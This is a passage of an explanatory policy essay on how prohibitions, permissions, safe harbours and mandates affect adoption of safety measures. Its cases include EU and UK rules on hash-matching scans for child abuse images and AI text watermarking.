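# Permitting or requiring safety technology: which legal rule speeds adoption, and what it means for AI

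## What the law can do: forbid, permit, protect or require

A safety measure is a device, program or procedure meant to prevent harm, such as a seat belt, a bank's check for laundered money, or a test of an artificial intelligence (AI) system before its release. A government can forbid a safety measure, often by accident, through a law with some other purpose. It can also permit the measure, protect the firms that use it from lawsuits, or require firms to use it. The choice affects how many firms adopt the measure and how quickly, and legislators now face it for AI.

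In 2026, two of these rules applied to the same technology in different parts of Europe. Many online services search for images of child sexual abuse by hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint (a "hash") of each file and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. Messaging and webmail firms in the European Union lost their clear legal basis for doing this on 3 April 2026, when a temporary exception to EU privacy law expired, and regained it only on 31 July. The dates come from *EU Failure on Child Safety*, a campaign page by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that maintains such lists and wants a permanent EU law. Meanwhile, the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, was pressing file-sharing sites to install the same kind of software. On 21 April, Ofcom announced in an update to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken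 by file-sharing and file-storage services* (2025) that the site Pixeldrain had installed it after Ofcom raised concerns.

The EU exception concerned private messages, whereas the British measure, as Ofcom's *File-storage and file-sharing* (2025) explains, applies only to content that users communicate publicly. The technology is much the same in both places, but firms in the EU that wanted to scan could not be sure they were allowed to, while some sites with British users came under pressure to start scanning. The British rules cover such sites even if the business behind them is based abroad.

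### Seven kinds of rule

The table lists the main options, roughly in order of how much they demand of a firm.

| Rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Makes use of the measure unlawful, whether or not the law names it | EU privacy law generally bars messaging services from scanning the content of messages. |
| Permission | Makes use of the measure lawful without requiring it | Since 31 July 2026 EU law has let messaging firms scan for child abuse images if they choose to. |
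| Permission with a safe harbour | Adds protection from liability or penalty for those who meet stated conditions | US law shields a bank from its customers' lawsuits when it reports a suspicious transaction, even if no rule demanded the report. |
| Pledge | Commits firms in public, with no legal penalty for failure | In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard on nearly all new US cars by 2022. |
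| Supply duty | Requires a firm to install or offer the measure, whether or not anyone uses it | Carmakers must fit seat belts in new US cars. |
| Use duty | Requires people or firms to use the measure | Nearly every US state requires drivers to wear the belt. |
| Performance standard | Sets the result and leaves the means open | A government caps a car's emissions and lets the maker choose the technology. |

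The last three are mandates, meaning legal duties backed by penalties. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a study of safety rules for high-hazard industries, uses "regulation" only for binding commands, which excludes permissions and pledges. That definition suits a study of how to write commands, but it is too narrow for someone who wants a measure adopted and hasn't yet decided whether a command is necessary.

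Prohibitions are often unclear. The IWF maintains that EU law did not explicitly ban detecting abuse images during the gap, but that firms had no clear legal basis for it and could expect countries to interpret the rules differently. A cautious firm may respond to this uncertainty much as it would to a ban.

The EU's remedy was a derogation, a limited exception to a law that would otherwise forbid the act. The *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) suspends two articles on the confidentiality of communications for firms that scan for child abuse. It leaves the EU's general data protection law in force, so a firm still needs a legal ground for its scanning under that law. To use the derogation, a firm must also assess the privacy risks of its technology, consult the data protection authority and have a person confirm any newly detected image before reporting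 it. A permission can thus carry demanding conditions, but a firm that finds them too burdensome can choose not to scan.

A permission makes an act lawful, but someone injured by the act may still sue over how the firm carried it out. A safe harbour limits those claims, or the penalties a regulator can impose, provided the firm has met the conditions.

The law can impose a supply duty on the manufacturers of a safety technology or a use duty on the people meant to use it. In the National Academies' account of road safety, federal standards make carmakers build in features that protect occupants, while state laws govern seat belt use. An agency can inspect the few dozen manufacturers, but the police can check millions of drivers only now and then.

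A performance standard makes the firm answer for a result, and its force depends on where the regulator sets the target. In *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues contrast an emission limit with a design standard, which prescribes the equipment, such as a rule that every car must carry a specific type of catalytic converter to clean its exhaust gas. In practice, a performance standard can amount to a design standard. The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* cites the US Office of Management and Budget, which objects to the label "performance standard" where a rule leaves "only one feasible way to meet it". The same article notes that inspectors need some way to measure the result, which is hard when, for instance, emissions come from hundreds of thousands of smokestacks and pipes.

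The National Academies also distinguish between commands that target one cause of harm, such as a rule to install a particular type of valve, and commands that target the whole problem. The second kind may require a firm to analyse its own risks and run a safety programme, or simply to keep its workplace free from recognised hazards. Rules that require risk analysis leave managers to work out the precautions. They suit industries where firms differ widely and know more about their own operations than the regulator does, though a firm can also comply without making a serious effort.

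### How the British rules combine several kinds

Real laws mix these types, as the British rules on abuse images do. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to take proportionate measures against illegal content but does not name hash matching. Ofcom's code of practice recommends hash matching for file-sharing services of any size that are at high risk of hosting abuse images, but a service may choose other measures.

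Section 49 of the Act gives firms a reason to follow the code by adding a safe harbour to the mandate. A provider that takes the recommended measures counts as complying with the duty. A provider can also comply by using other measures, but Ofcom must then consider how far they extend across the service and whether they protect free expression and privacy. For a small site without a legal department, this probably makes the recommended software the obvious choice, even though no statute requires it.

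The weak point of this arrangement is that it relies on firms to assess their own risk. A site that rates itself low-risk falls outside the recommendation. Pixeldrain revised its risk assessment upwards as well as installing the software. In February 2026, Ofcom provisionally found that the provider of another site, Im.ge, had not carried out a proper assessment, and proposed to treat the site as if it had rated itself high-risk.

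Ofcom also has a stronger power to require a service to use particular accredited detection technology. It could not yet use that power in May 2026, when it published its final advice to the government. A minister first had to approve minimum accuracy standards, and someone then had to set up a process to accredit tools against them. A legislature can pass a mandate before anyone has decided which products satisfy it, but the mandate changes little until someone does.

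The recommendations keep growing. Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026) announced stricter rules in November. They extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to the IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

### Liability alongside the rules

Liability, the legal obligation to pay for harm one has caused, applies alongside every legal option in the table. Courts usually decide it after the event, and in accident cases they usually base it on negligence, a failure to take the care a reasonable person would take. A court may therefore find a firm negligent for leaving out a measure that no statute requires. The National Academies give the example of building staff who put out small signs to warn passers-by of a wet floor. The prospect of paying for a fall can lead staff to do this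 even when no rule requires signs.

A firm's liability also depends on which kind of rule applies, and the effects vary by country. If the law bans a safety measure, a firm has a good defence against the claim that it should have used it. Once the law permits the measure, the firm loses that defence and takes a larger legal risk by declining a cheap and effective precaution. A safe harbour for firms that use a measure does not necessarily protect firms that do not. A pledge carries no penalty of its own, but an injured person's lawyer may cite it as evidence of what the industry thought reasonable. Breaking a mandate often counts heavily against a firm, and complying with one is not always a complete defence.

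Even when the law only permits a safety measure, a firm that ignores it usually risks liability. How much pressure this puts on the firm depends on whether victims can trace their injury to the missing precaution and afford to sue. A pedestrian hit by a car can usually trace the injury, but this is much harder for a person whose abuse images circulate through thousands of accounts.

### Four meanings of adoption

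Saying that an industry has adopted a safety measure can mean that the measure is available, that firms have installed it, that people use it, or that it is effective. For seat belts, these would be a showroom selling belts as an extra, a car having belts, a driver buckling one, and a driver surviving a crash because of it. A law can bring about one of these without the next. Uptake is the share of potential users who use a measure, which is the third meaning.

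Hash matching shows how much a technology's availability, installation, use and effect can differ. It is widely available, and a small site can get it through an outside supplier. Ofcom's account of its dealings with Pixeldrain, 1Fichier and Gofile covers installation but gives no count of the images the software has since caught. The European Union requires more from firms that rely on its derogation. They must publish the volume of data they process, which measures use. They must also publish the number of cases they identify and the rate of false alarms, which bear on effect.

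Even those figures don't measure the harm itself. Ofcom recommends perceptual hash matching, which can recognise a slightly altered copy of a known image. The older cryptographic type cannot do this, and neither type can recognise an image that nobody has put on a list. The IWF points out that generative AI now produces new abuse images. A service could scan every upload, report full use of the measure, and still miss all of these new images.

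Uptake figures can also rise because sites without the technology leave. In June 2025, about three months into its programme, Ofcom opened investigations into seven file-sharing sites. By April 2026 six of them had become unavailable to British users, and the seventh, Im.ge, was still under investigation. The share of remaining sites with hash matching rose partly because of these departures. The departures may still have protected people in Britain, who could no longer reach what those sites held. But some of the traffic had only moved, since two of the sites under investigation were redirecting users to Pixeldrain, which is how Ofcom learned of it.

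For these reasons, each figure in the later steps comes with a note of which of the four it measures.

### The AI safety measures in view

An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from large amounts of data. Its developers did not write that behaviour out line by line, and they cannot read from the code everything the model will do. Five measures against the resulting risks come up most often in proposals for legislation:

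- Tests before release, in which the developer or an outside examiner tries to make the model do something dangerous, such as explain how to build a weapon or break into a computer, before the public can use it.
- Misuse filters, which check users' requests and the model's answers and block harmful ones. They resemble image scanning, except that a filter usually has to judge words nobody has seen before, where hash matching looks up a known fingerprint.
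- Labels on generated content, either visible or hidden in the file, which mark a picture, recording or text as the work of AI.
- Incident reports, in which a developer tells a regulator or the public about a harm or a near miss, as airlines do after a dangerous landing.
- Sharing of threat information, in which developers warn one another or the government about attackers and their methods, for example a form of words that gets past a filter.

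The four meanings of adoption apply here as well. A method for testing models can exist without any developer having a team to run it, and a developer with such a team can still skip the test on a model it is hurrying to release. If the team runs the test, the test may miss the danger, or the company may release the model despite the result. Labels also depend on other firms, because a label can't help a reader if the website that hosts the picture strips it out on upload.

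Which rule suits each of these measures depends on why firms are not already using it. Some EU messaging firms were scanning voluntarily and needed the law to let them continue. Pixeldrain, 1Fichier and Gofile installed hash matching only after a regulator that could enforce a legal duty contacted them. Which obstacles require a duty rather than just permission?

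## Find out what is holding adoption back

Lifting a ban on a safety measure helps firms that fear breaking the law, but not firms that expect the measure to lose them money. The two look alike from outside, since neither uses the measure and both may blame the law. A legislator therefore needs to find out what is stopping firms before choosing a rule.

### Six obstacles

The obstacle may be a legal ban, or doubt about whether one applies, as it was for the messaging firms that lost their clear basis for scanning in April 2026. In such cases, use changes with the law. Firms stop using the measure when an exception lapses and start again when it returns, or they use it in one country but not in another. A restriction on a related activity can have a similar effect. Miller and Tucker (2009), in *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, found that US state laws limiting hospitals' release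 of patient information cut their adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24%, although the laws did not forbid those records.

Often the law allows the measure, but the firm would pay for it and other people would benefit. Economists call a harm or benefit that falls on outsiders an externality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes AI risks in these terms. Many of the possible harms would fall on third parties, and a developer has less reason to prevent a harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. This obstacle is likely when the measure protects people who are not the firm's customers, and when firms would decline to pay for it even if all their rivals paid.

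A firm's business clients can also capture some of the benefits of its safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run chatbots on it. The supplier decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then negotiates an access fee with each agency. The agencies choose their own safety spending and compete for sales. The supplier's safety work reduces accidents at every agency, but the supplier gets only part of the gain from each negotiation, so it may spend less than would be best for the industry. Together, the agencies would be willing to pay for more safety work, but the supplier does not receive that payment because it bargains with each agency separately.

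In this model, agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. The safety report, by contrast, warns that firms which invest heavily in precautions may lose ground to faster rivals. The two differ because Tsoy assumes that the agency bears the losses from an accident, through fines or a damaged reputation, and leaves out catastrophic risks. Competition gives no such push towards safety if the victims are strangers who can't trace the harm.

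A firm may be willing to bear the cost of adoption but hold back because its rivals have not adopted. This first-mover cost disappears once every rival adopts, whereas an externality remains. OpenAI faced this problem with watermarks, hidden patterns in generated text that software can later detect. In April 2023, nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI surveyed said they would use the product less if it had watermarks and a rival's did not, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Simon Willison (2024). Some developers' safety policies reflect a similar worry. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer could consider deploying an unsafe model if competitors had started to do so. The EU's AI Office would accept such a clause only in exceptional circumstances. One way to recognise a first-mover problem is to ask the firm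 whether it would support an industry-wide duty.

A safety measure can also create evidence against the firm that uses it. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents before trial, a stage known as discovery. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology*, describe a patient left quadriplegic by surgery. The patient's lawyers at first blamed the surgeon, but then a time-stamp in the hospital's electronic records cast doubt on whether the anaesthesiologist had been in the room throughout. From 1996 onwards, various states introduced rules that made such records easier to obtain. Miller and Tucker found that hospitals became one-third less likely to adopt electronic records after their state did so.

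The effect was stronger in states with more malpractice claims of the kind that electronic records could support, so fear of lawsuits is a plausible explanation. That fear may have been exaggerated, since an earlier survey of 41 malpractice cases, cited in the paper, found none in which an automated record had hurt the defence. But adoption depends on the risk managers perceive. Miller and Tucker suggest clearer procedures, so that hospitals know how much extra risk they are taking on. They don't conclude that courts should ignore electronic records, since these can expose negligent care.

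People don't always use the safety measures they are given. A bank can buy software that uses AI to sift warnings of cyberattacks, and its analysts can ignore the results. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* (2026) reports a survey of finance practitioners in which half rated trust in AI recommendations a major challenge and another 28.6% rated it a significant one. The percentages would fit a sample of just 14 people, so they illustrate the problem more than they measure it. When users refuse a measure, it is installed more widely than it is used, and a firm that expects them to refuse may never install it. In OpenAI's 2023 survey, 69% of ChatGPT users thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations.

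The measure may also not work well yet. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) when it is set to wrongly flag no more than about 1% of unmarked ones. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%. Legal permission won't improve those figures, though a penalty might if it gives companies a reason to pay for research. Tests by outsiders are the best way to recognise this obstacle, because a firm that dislikes a measure for other reasons may also say that it doesn't work.

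### The adoption test

A simple test puts most of these obstacles on one scale. A firm adopts a safety measure when:

**commercial benefit + liability avoided > cost + legal risk of using the measure**

Commercial benefit is what the measure earns or saves, and it is negative if customers leave. Liability avoided is how much less the firm expects to pay people it harms. Cost covers buying and running the measure. The legal risk of using it is the fines and lawsuits it may bring, such as a privacy penalty for scanning messages. All four are expected amounts, so a one-in-ten chance of a 30 million fine counts as 3 million.

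In this invented example, amounts are in millions. A safety measure would cost a firm 4 and bring it 1 in commercial benefit. The firm expects to pay 6 in damages without the measure and 4 with it, so the liability avoided is 2. It is unclear whether privacy law allows the measure, and the firm puts that legal risk at 3.

| Rule | Commercial benefit | Liability avoided | Penalty avoided | Cost | Legal risk | Net |
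|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure legally doubtful | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 | -4 |
| Permission | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | -1 |
| Permission and a safe harbour for adopters | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Permission and a duty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | +2 |
| Permission and unconditional immunity | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | -3 |

Permission removes the legal risk, but the firm would still lose 1 by adopting, so it would not want to.

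A safe harbour worth 2 cuts the damages that an adopter expects to pay from 4 to 2. A firm without the measure still expects to pay 6, so adopting now avoids 4 and the net gain from adopting rises to +1. A duty with an expected penalty of 3 instead makes refusing more expensive, and gives a net gain of +2. A credible threat of regulation can act like a smaller penalty. If inspectors were so few that the expected penalty fell below 1, the firm would still be better off breaking the rule.

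The order of the steps also matters. If the legislature imposed the duty without first lifting the privacy restriction, the net would be -1, and the firm would have to break one of the two laws.

A firm with unconditional immunity expects to pay no damages whether or not it adopts the measure, so adopting no longer saves it any. The net falls to -3, which is worse than under permission alone. To encourage a measure by reducing liability, a legislator has to make the protection depend on using it.

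A second firm has the same figures, except that its commercial benefit is 5, perhaps because its customers care more about safety. While the measure is legally doubtful, the firm's net benefit is 0, so it has no reason to adopt it. Permission alone raises the net benefit to +3. A duty would add inspectors and paperwork without changing what this firm does, whereas the first firm would not have adopted the measure without a duty or a safe harbour. The best rule therefore depends on what is holding firms back. Many industries contain both kinds of firm, and in those industries permission will lead some firms to adopt the measure, but adoption will then stall.

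Tsoy's model of AI suppliers gives a similar result for duties. A minimum safety level below what the agencies already choose changes nothing. A higher one raises spending on safety but cuts profits, and a very strict rule might drive the supplier out of the market. The adoption test doesn't include the option to leave, but most of the file-sharing sites that Ofcom investigated in June 2025 became unavailable to British users.

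### What the test leaves out

The test treats each firm as if it decided alone, but many safety measures are worth more as more firms adopt them, which economists call a network effect. An electronic medical record, for example, is more useful to a hospital when nearby hospitals can read it. According to a University of Virginia news article about the 2009 privacy study, one hospital's adoption raised the probability that a neighbouring hospital would adopt by 7%, but only in states without the extra privacy laws. This fits what hospital administrators and software designers had complained about, that the laws made exchanging records harder and more expensive.

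A network effect can stall adoption across an industry. Suppose, in the invented example, that the first firm's net benefit rises by 0.1 for each other firm that joins. Under permission alone, that benefit starts at -1, so the firm will wait until more than ten others have joined, and they may be waiting too. A duty or subsidy that lasted until enough firms had joined could end the waiting, and firms might then keep using the measure without it.

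Shared standards matter for the same reason, since labels on AI-generated content depend on other companies' software. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* (2026) reports that OpenAI joined the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition behind a common format for recording where a file came from, and adopted SynthID, a watermark developed by its rival Google. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but according to the article, the practical effect depends on adoption beyond the companies already involved. No firm can establish a shared standard alone, however much it spends, so a government may achieve more by helping firms agree on one than by fining them.

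Reputational damage is hard to value in money, and it may fall on the wrong firm. Tsoy's model starts from the assumption that an accident damages the reputation of the agency whose chatbot misbehaved, but not the supplier's. If that is roughly right, bad publicity will do little to make the supplier fix the underlying AI model, even though it is the company best placed to do so.

The test also assumes that managers estimate the risks correctly. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers of frontier AI start-ups, the companies building the most advanced models, are under pressure to win the race for market dominance and to keep the company alive, which together push their care about rare disasters further below the efficient level. In the invented example, a manager who put the liability avoided at 0.5 when it was really 2 would turn down a safe harbour that should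 have been enough, because the net would appear to be -0.5. The paper argues from incentives, and its evidence includes press reports of companies putting products ahead of safety research, so it doesn't show how large the error is. But if managers misjudge risk badly, a rule that tells them what to do will work better than one that changes a calculation they are already getting wrong.

### How to diagnose a real case

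Nobody outside a firm can know the four numbers exactly, and firms seldom do either. Comparisons can still show which number is holding adoption back.

A first step is to compare adoption among firms of different sizes. In the study of court rules, the rules deterred smaller hospitals most. Miller and Tucker suggest that small hospitals struggle with the fixed cost of keeping records fit for a lawsuit, such as the cost of systems that log every correction accurately. If large firms adopt a measure and small ones don't, a fixed cost or a shortage of expertise is a likely cause, and shared tools may help more than a penalty. If firms of every size hold back, a legal ban or a measure that doesn't work becomes a more likely cause.

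A comparison of places with and without a law is stronger evidence, particularly if places changed the law at different times. The study of court rules followed hospitals from 1994 to 2007 as one state after another changed its rules, and used hospitals in the remaining states to estimate what might have happened without the change. States that change their rules may differ in other ways, so Miller and Tucker also accounted for other reforms to malpractice law and ran checks designed to expose a false result.

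Watermarks offer a cruder comparison. By August 2024, OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again* (2024). The company said at the time that translating or rewording the text could defeat it. In October 2026 OpenAI announced it would use text watermarks. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) attributes the move to the EU's AI Act, which requires companies to make generated text identifiable by machine. Rijo reports that the company would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks, while business customers who reach its models through their own software could opt in. Anthropic went further and began marking the output of its rival model, Claude, worldwide, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026).

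The watermark was still weak against editing when OpenAI adopted it, so weakness alone can't explain the earlier delay. The timing suggests that OpenAI had lacked a reason to adopt it, and the survey of its users suggests why. Anthropic's decision is some evidence that marking text everywhere is commercially viable for a developer. OpenAI was still right about the technical weakness. The EU's duty overcame the commercial obstacle but not the technical one, so it has got watermarks installed, with only a modest effect so far.

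The remaining method is to ask firms why they don't use a measure, and then check whether their conduct fits their answer. The finance practitioners named three barriers to AI security tools: fragmented computer systems, limited expertise and regulatory constraints. If a legislator heard only about the regulatory constraints and relaxed the rules, banks might still lack the data and staff to use the tools.

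American firms' sharing of information about cyberattacks shows why the obstacles firms name should be checked against their conduct. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected firms that shared such information from some lawsuits and from competition law. *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that 35 industry groups pressed Congress in November 2026 to extend the protection before it ran out in December. The groups cite legal risk as the obstacle. If legal risk were the main obstacle, sharing should have flourished while the protection was in force and collapsed when it lapsed.

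Participation in the government's own sharing channel fell while the Act was in force. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, examined a free, voluntary service for exchanging warnings automatically. The number of non-federal participants fell from 252 in 2020 to 87 in 2024. The volume of warnings rose tenfold between 2023 and 2024, but one private firm supplied 89% of those in the public collection. The inspector general blamed inadequate outreach. Officials also said that the service depends on others contributing, so each departure probably made it less valuable to those who stayed. Only 10 of the 135 participants the auditors approached gave their views. The non-federal participants they interviewed found the service useful, but this is little evidence of why others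 had left.

There is less evidence on what happened when the protection lapsed. It expired on 30 September 2025, and about a month later a senior official said that sharing was "holding steady", according to The Record's *Cyber info sharing 'holding steady' despite lapse in CISA 2015, official says* (2025). The official gave no figures and still called the law "core and critical". Firms may also have expected Congress to cover them retroactively, since a Senate bill proposed this. An opinion article, CyberScoop's *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025), argued that each day without the law was eroding trust. Congress restored the protection on 12 November, initially only until the end of January 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025) records. Six weeks is too short to show what firms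 would do if the protection ended permanently.

Almost two thirds of the service's non-federal participants left while the law still protected them, so renewing it is unlikely to bring them back by itself. The industry groups may still be right that some firms would stop sharing if the protection ended.

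## Lift a legal ban: scanning messages for known abuse images

If firms want to use a safety measure and only the law stops them, lifting the ban ought to be enough for them to adopt it. The scanning of private messages in the EU is an unusually good test of that idea because firms have twice lost and regained legal cover for it, and many of the same firms were involved each time.

### How hash matching works

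Analysts at an organisation such as the IWF confirm that a picture is illegal before its hash goes on the list, and nobody can turn the hash back into the picture. The service can compare a user's image with the list without a human reviewer seeing it, as PPC Land's *Google lost EU legal cover to scan for child abuse images* points out. If the image matches an entry, the service can remove it, close the account and send a report. Most reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American organisation that passes them to police forces around the world.

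A cryptographic hash such as MD5 is computed from a file's exact data, so changing one pixel gives a completely different result. It therefore misses altered copies, and an offender can defeat it by saving the picture again at slightly lower quality.

A perceptual hash describes how the picture looks. A simple version works like this:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 cells and remove the colour, which leaves 64 shades of grey.
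2. Work out the average shade.
3. Write 1 for each cell brighter than the average and 0 for every other cell. Those 64 digits are the hash.
4. Compare it with each hash on the list by counting the positions where the digits differ.
5. Declare a match if the count is no higher than a threshold, say 5.

Resizing or compressing a picture changes only a few cells, so an edited copy might differ from the original in two or three positions. Two unrelated pictures would differ in about 32. If the digits were random, the chance of an innocent picture differing from a particular entry in at most 5 positions would be about 1 in 2 trillion. Accidental matches are more common than that because real pictures aren't random (many have a bright sky above dark ground) and a list can hold millions of entries. PhotoDNA, a widely used tool, describes the picture in more detail but also measures the distance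 between two descriptions and applies a threshold. Raising the threshold catches copies that have been edited more heavily, but it also wrongly flags more innocent pictures.

Changing the threshold does not help detect images that are missing from the list. This problem is growing, because the IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. (Testing whether an AI model can produce such images is a separate legal problem, because making one is a crime.) To look for new material, firms use classifiers, which are programs trained on examples to estimate whether an unfamiliar image or conversation is abusive.

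End-to-end encryption is a separate obstacle to scanning. It scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can read it, so the service carrying the message cannot compare its contents with the list. The IWF favours "upload prevention", which checks an image against the list before it is encrypted and sent.

### The first lapse, 2020 to 2021

Until December 2020, only general data protection law governed scanning messages for known abuse images. Then a new EU telecoms law widened the definition of an electronic communications service to include internet messaging and webmail, which brought those services under the ePrivacy Directive from 21 December. The directive protects the confidentiality of communications and has no specific provision on detecting child abuse. According to the preamble to the EU's 2026 derogation, firms could therefore no longer rely on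 data protection law alone. National governments could have passed exceptions, but not all did, so the new definition left firms facing a ban.

According to *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*, by Thorn, an American charity that develops detection technology, many companies kept scanning and accepted the legal risk, while others stopped. Facebook was among those that stopped. Reports concerning the EU fell by about 58%.

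The sources give the same number but different periods. The IWF describes a fall over 18 weeks and Thorn a fall over a year, while NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* describes a fall from December 2020 until the derogation took effect in the summer of 2021. NCMEC received the reports, so its account is probably the most reliable. The figure measures the use of scanning only indirectly, because the number of reports also depends on how much abuse material people send.

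Detections are spread unevenly among companies, so the 58% figure doesn't mean that 58% of firms stopped scanning. The European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025), an official review of the derogation, reports that Meta, which owns Facebook, identified 3.6 million items of abuse material concerning EU users in 2023. Microsoft identified about 9,000 and Google 1,558. One company's legal decision can therefore substantially change the EU total.

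The derogation appears to have worked at first. In 2022 NCMEC received 1.5 million reports concerning the EU, about 1 million of them from chat, messaging or email services.

But the permission did not keep firms scanning. Reports from those services fell from about 832,000 in 2023 to 344,000 in 2024, a 59% drop, although the law had not changed. NCMEC attributes the worldwide fall in reports that year partly to messaging services adopting end-to-end encryption and giving up detection. The number of files in the reports fell by only 23%, so some of the drop may reflect how firms group files into reports. Even so, commercial decisions to encrypt may have reduced reports about as much as the legal gap did, and a law that only permits scanning gives the government no way to object.

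### The second lapse, 2026

In December 2025 the Commission proposed extending the derogation by two years. Parliament wanted a shorter, narrower extension, and its talks with the Council, which represents national governments, failed. On 26 March 2026 members rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). The derogation expired on 3 April. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue to scan.

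Parliament's rules then helped to bring the derogation back. The Council adopted its own version on 2 July. A week later, members of Parliament voted 314 to 276 in favour of rejecting it, short of the 360 votes needed for an absolute majority of all members, which rejection requires at that stage, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). Members amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted communications, and a vote to reject the amended text failed by 276 to 286, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*.

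The European Parliament and Council's *Rozporządzenie Parlamentu Europejskiego i Rady (UE) 2026/1881* (2026), published in the Polish edition of the EU's Official Journal on 28 July, enters into force on the third day after publication and applies until 3 April 2028. Firms already using a technology before 31 July have until 1 April 2027 to complete the required consultation with their data protection authority, provided they began it by the end of August. No article retroactively legalises scanning done in the previous four months.

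No EU-wide count of reports for April to July 2026 appears to be public. The newest data NCMEC lists are for 2025, and firms' first reports under the new derogation are not due until February 2027. The best evidence comes from Germany, whose federal police had warned of a drastic fall in reports. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) gives the police's figures for the months before and after the lapse. In June, NCMEC was still sending more than 500 tips a day. The numbers had dropped slightly, but the police said that such figures often fluctuate and that they could not yet link the drop to the lapse.

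On a rough comparison, this is far from what happened in 2020. Germany received 205,728 tips in 2024, or about 17,000 a month, according to a joint release by its interior ministry, federal police and abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). A 58% fall would have left about 7,000 a month, whereas 500 a day is about 15,000 a month.

Part of the difference comes from the derogation's scope, not firms' courage. The derogation covers private messages but not public posts or cloud storage, as the news site CyberInsider notes, and firms can scan posts and cloud storage on other legal grounds. Chat, messaging and email services supplied 68% of the EU's reports in 2022 but 36% in 2024. If Germany's tips had the EU's 2024 mix and those services had stopped scanning, about 11,000 tips a month would have remained. The actual number was well above that, so most of the scanning probably continued.

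| | First lapse | Second lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 21 December 2020 to summer 2021 | 3 April to 31 July 2026 |
| Large firms | Some stopped, including Facebook | Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue |
| Reports (a proxy for use) | Down about 58% for the EU | Slightly down in Germany; no EU figure |

### Why large firms carried on without cover

Meister concludes from the German figures that the EU doesn't need a law permitting voluntary scanning. This is partly right for the largest companies. By the adoption test, they must have expected to lose less from the legal risk of scanning than from stopping. They had built their systems years before, the Commission and most national governments openly wanted them to scan, and a fine for doing so would have been politically awkward. According to Meister, they also cited other legal grounds, including the Digital Services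 Act (the EU's general law on illegal content online) and their own terms of service.

Still, these are four of the best-resourced companies in the world, and there is no comparable evidence about small services or about firms that were thinking of starting. In March, LinkedIn and TikTok joined the four in asking for an extension, but the IWF does not list them among the firms that reaffirmed their commitment when the law lapsed. They may well have continued too, though a firm that quietly stops has little reason to announce it.

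Facebook stopped scanning in 2020, but the same company, now called Meta, carried on in 2026 when the legal position was much the same. So a ban's effect depends a good deal on how firms interpret it and what they expect from regulators. An unclear ban most deters the firms that are most careful about the law.

The derogation's safeguards also lapsed. A firm that kept scanning on another legal ground no longer had to meet conditions such as human confirmation of new images, though general data protection law still applied. Parliament had refused the extension on privacy grounds, but these four services probably kept scanning in the same way at first, with fewer rules to follow.

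### The privacy objection

One objection to the permission is that almost everyone whose messages are scanned is under no suspicion. In 2024 Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as abuse material, roughly 1 in 370,000. The EU accepts in the law's preamble that voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, and that any such limit on their rights must be necessary and proportionate.

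In March 2026 members of the European Parliament wanted to narrow the permission, limiting scanning to material already identified or flagged and to users whom a judicial authority reasonably suspected of a connection with abuse material. They also wanted to exclude encrypted messages and traffic data, meaning records of who contacted whom and when. The Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* quotes Birgit Sippel, who led the work on the bill, arguing that only a proportionate law would survive in court.

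The final law contains only one of these limits, the one on encryption. Firms may still look for new images and for grooming, an adult's attempts to win a child's trust for sexual purposes. Software that scans text may only detect patterns that point to abuse, and firms must delete the data within 12 months.

Errors are the other half of the objection. The Commission collected these figures from firms:

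| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items acted on |
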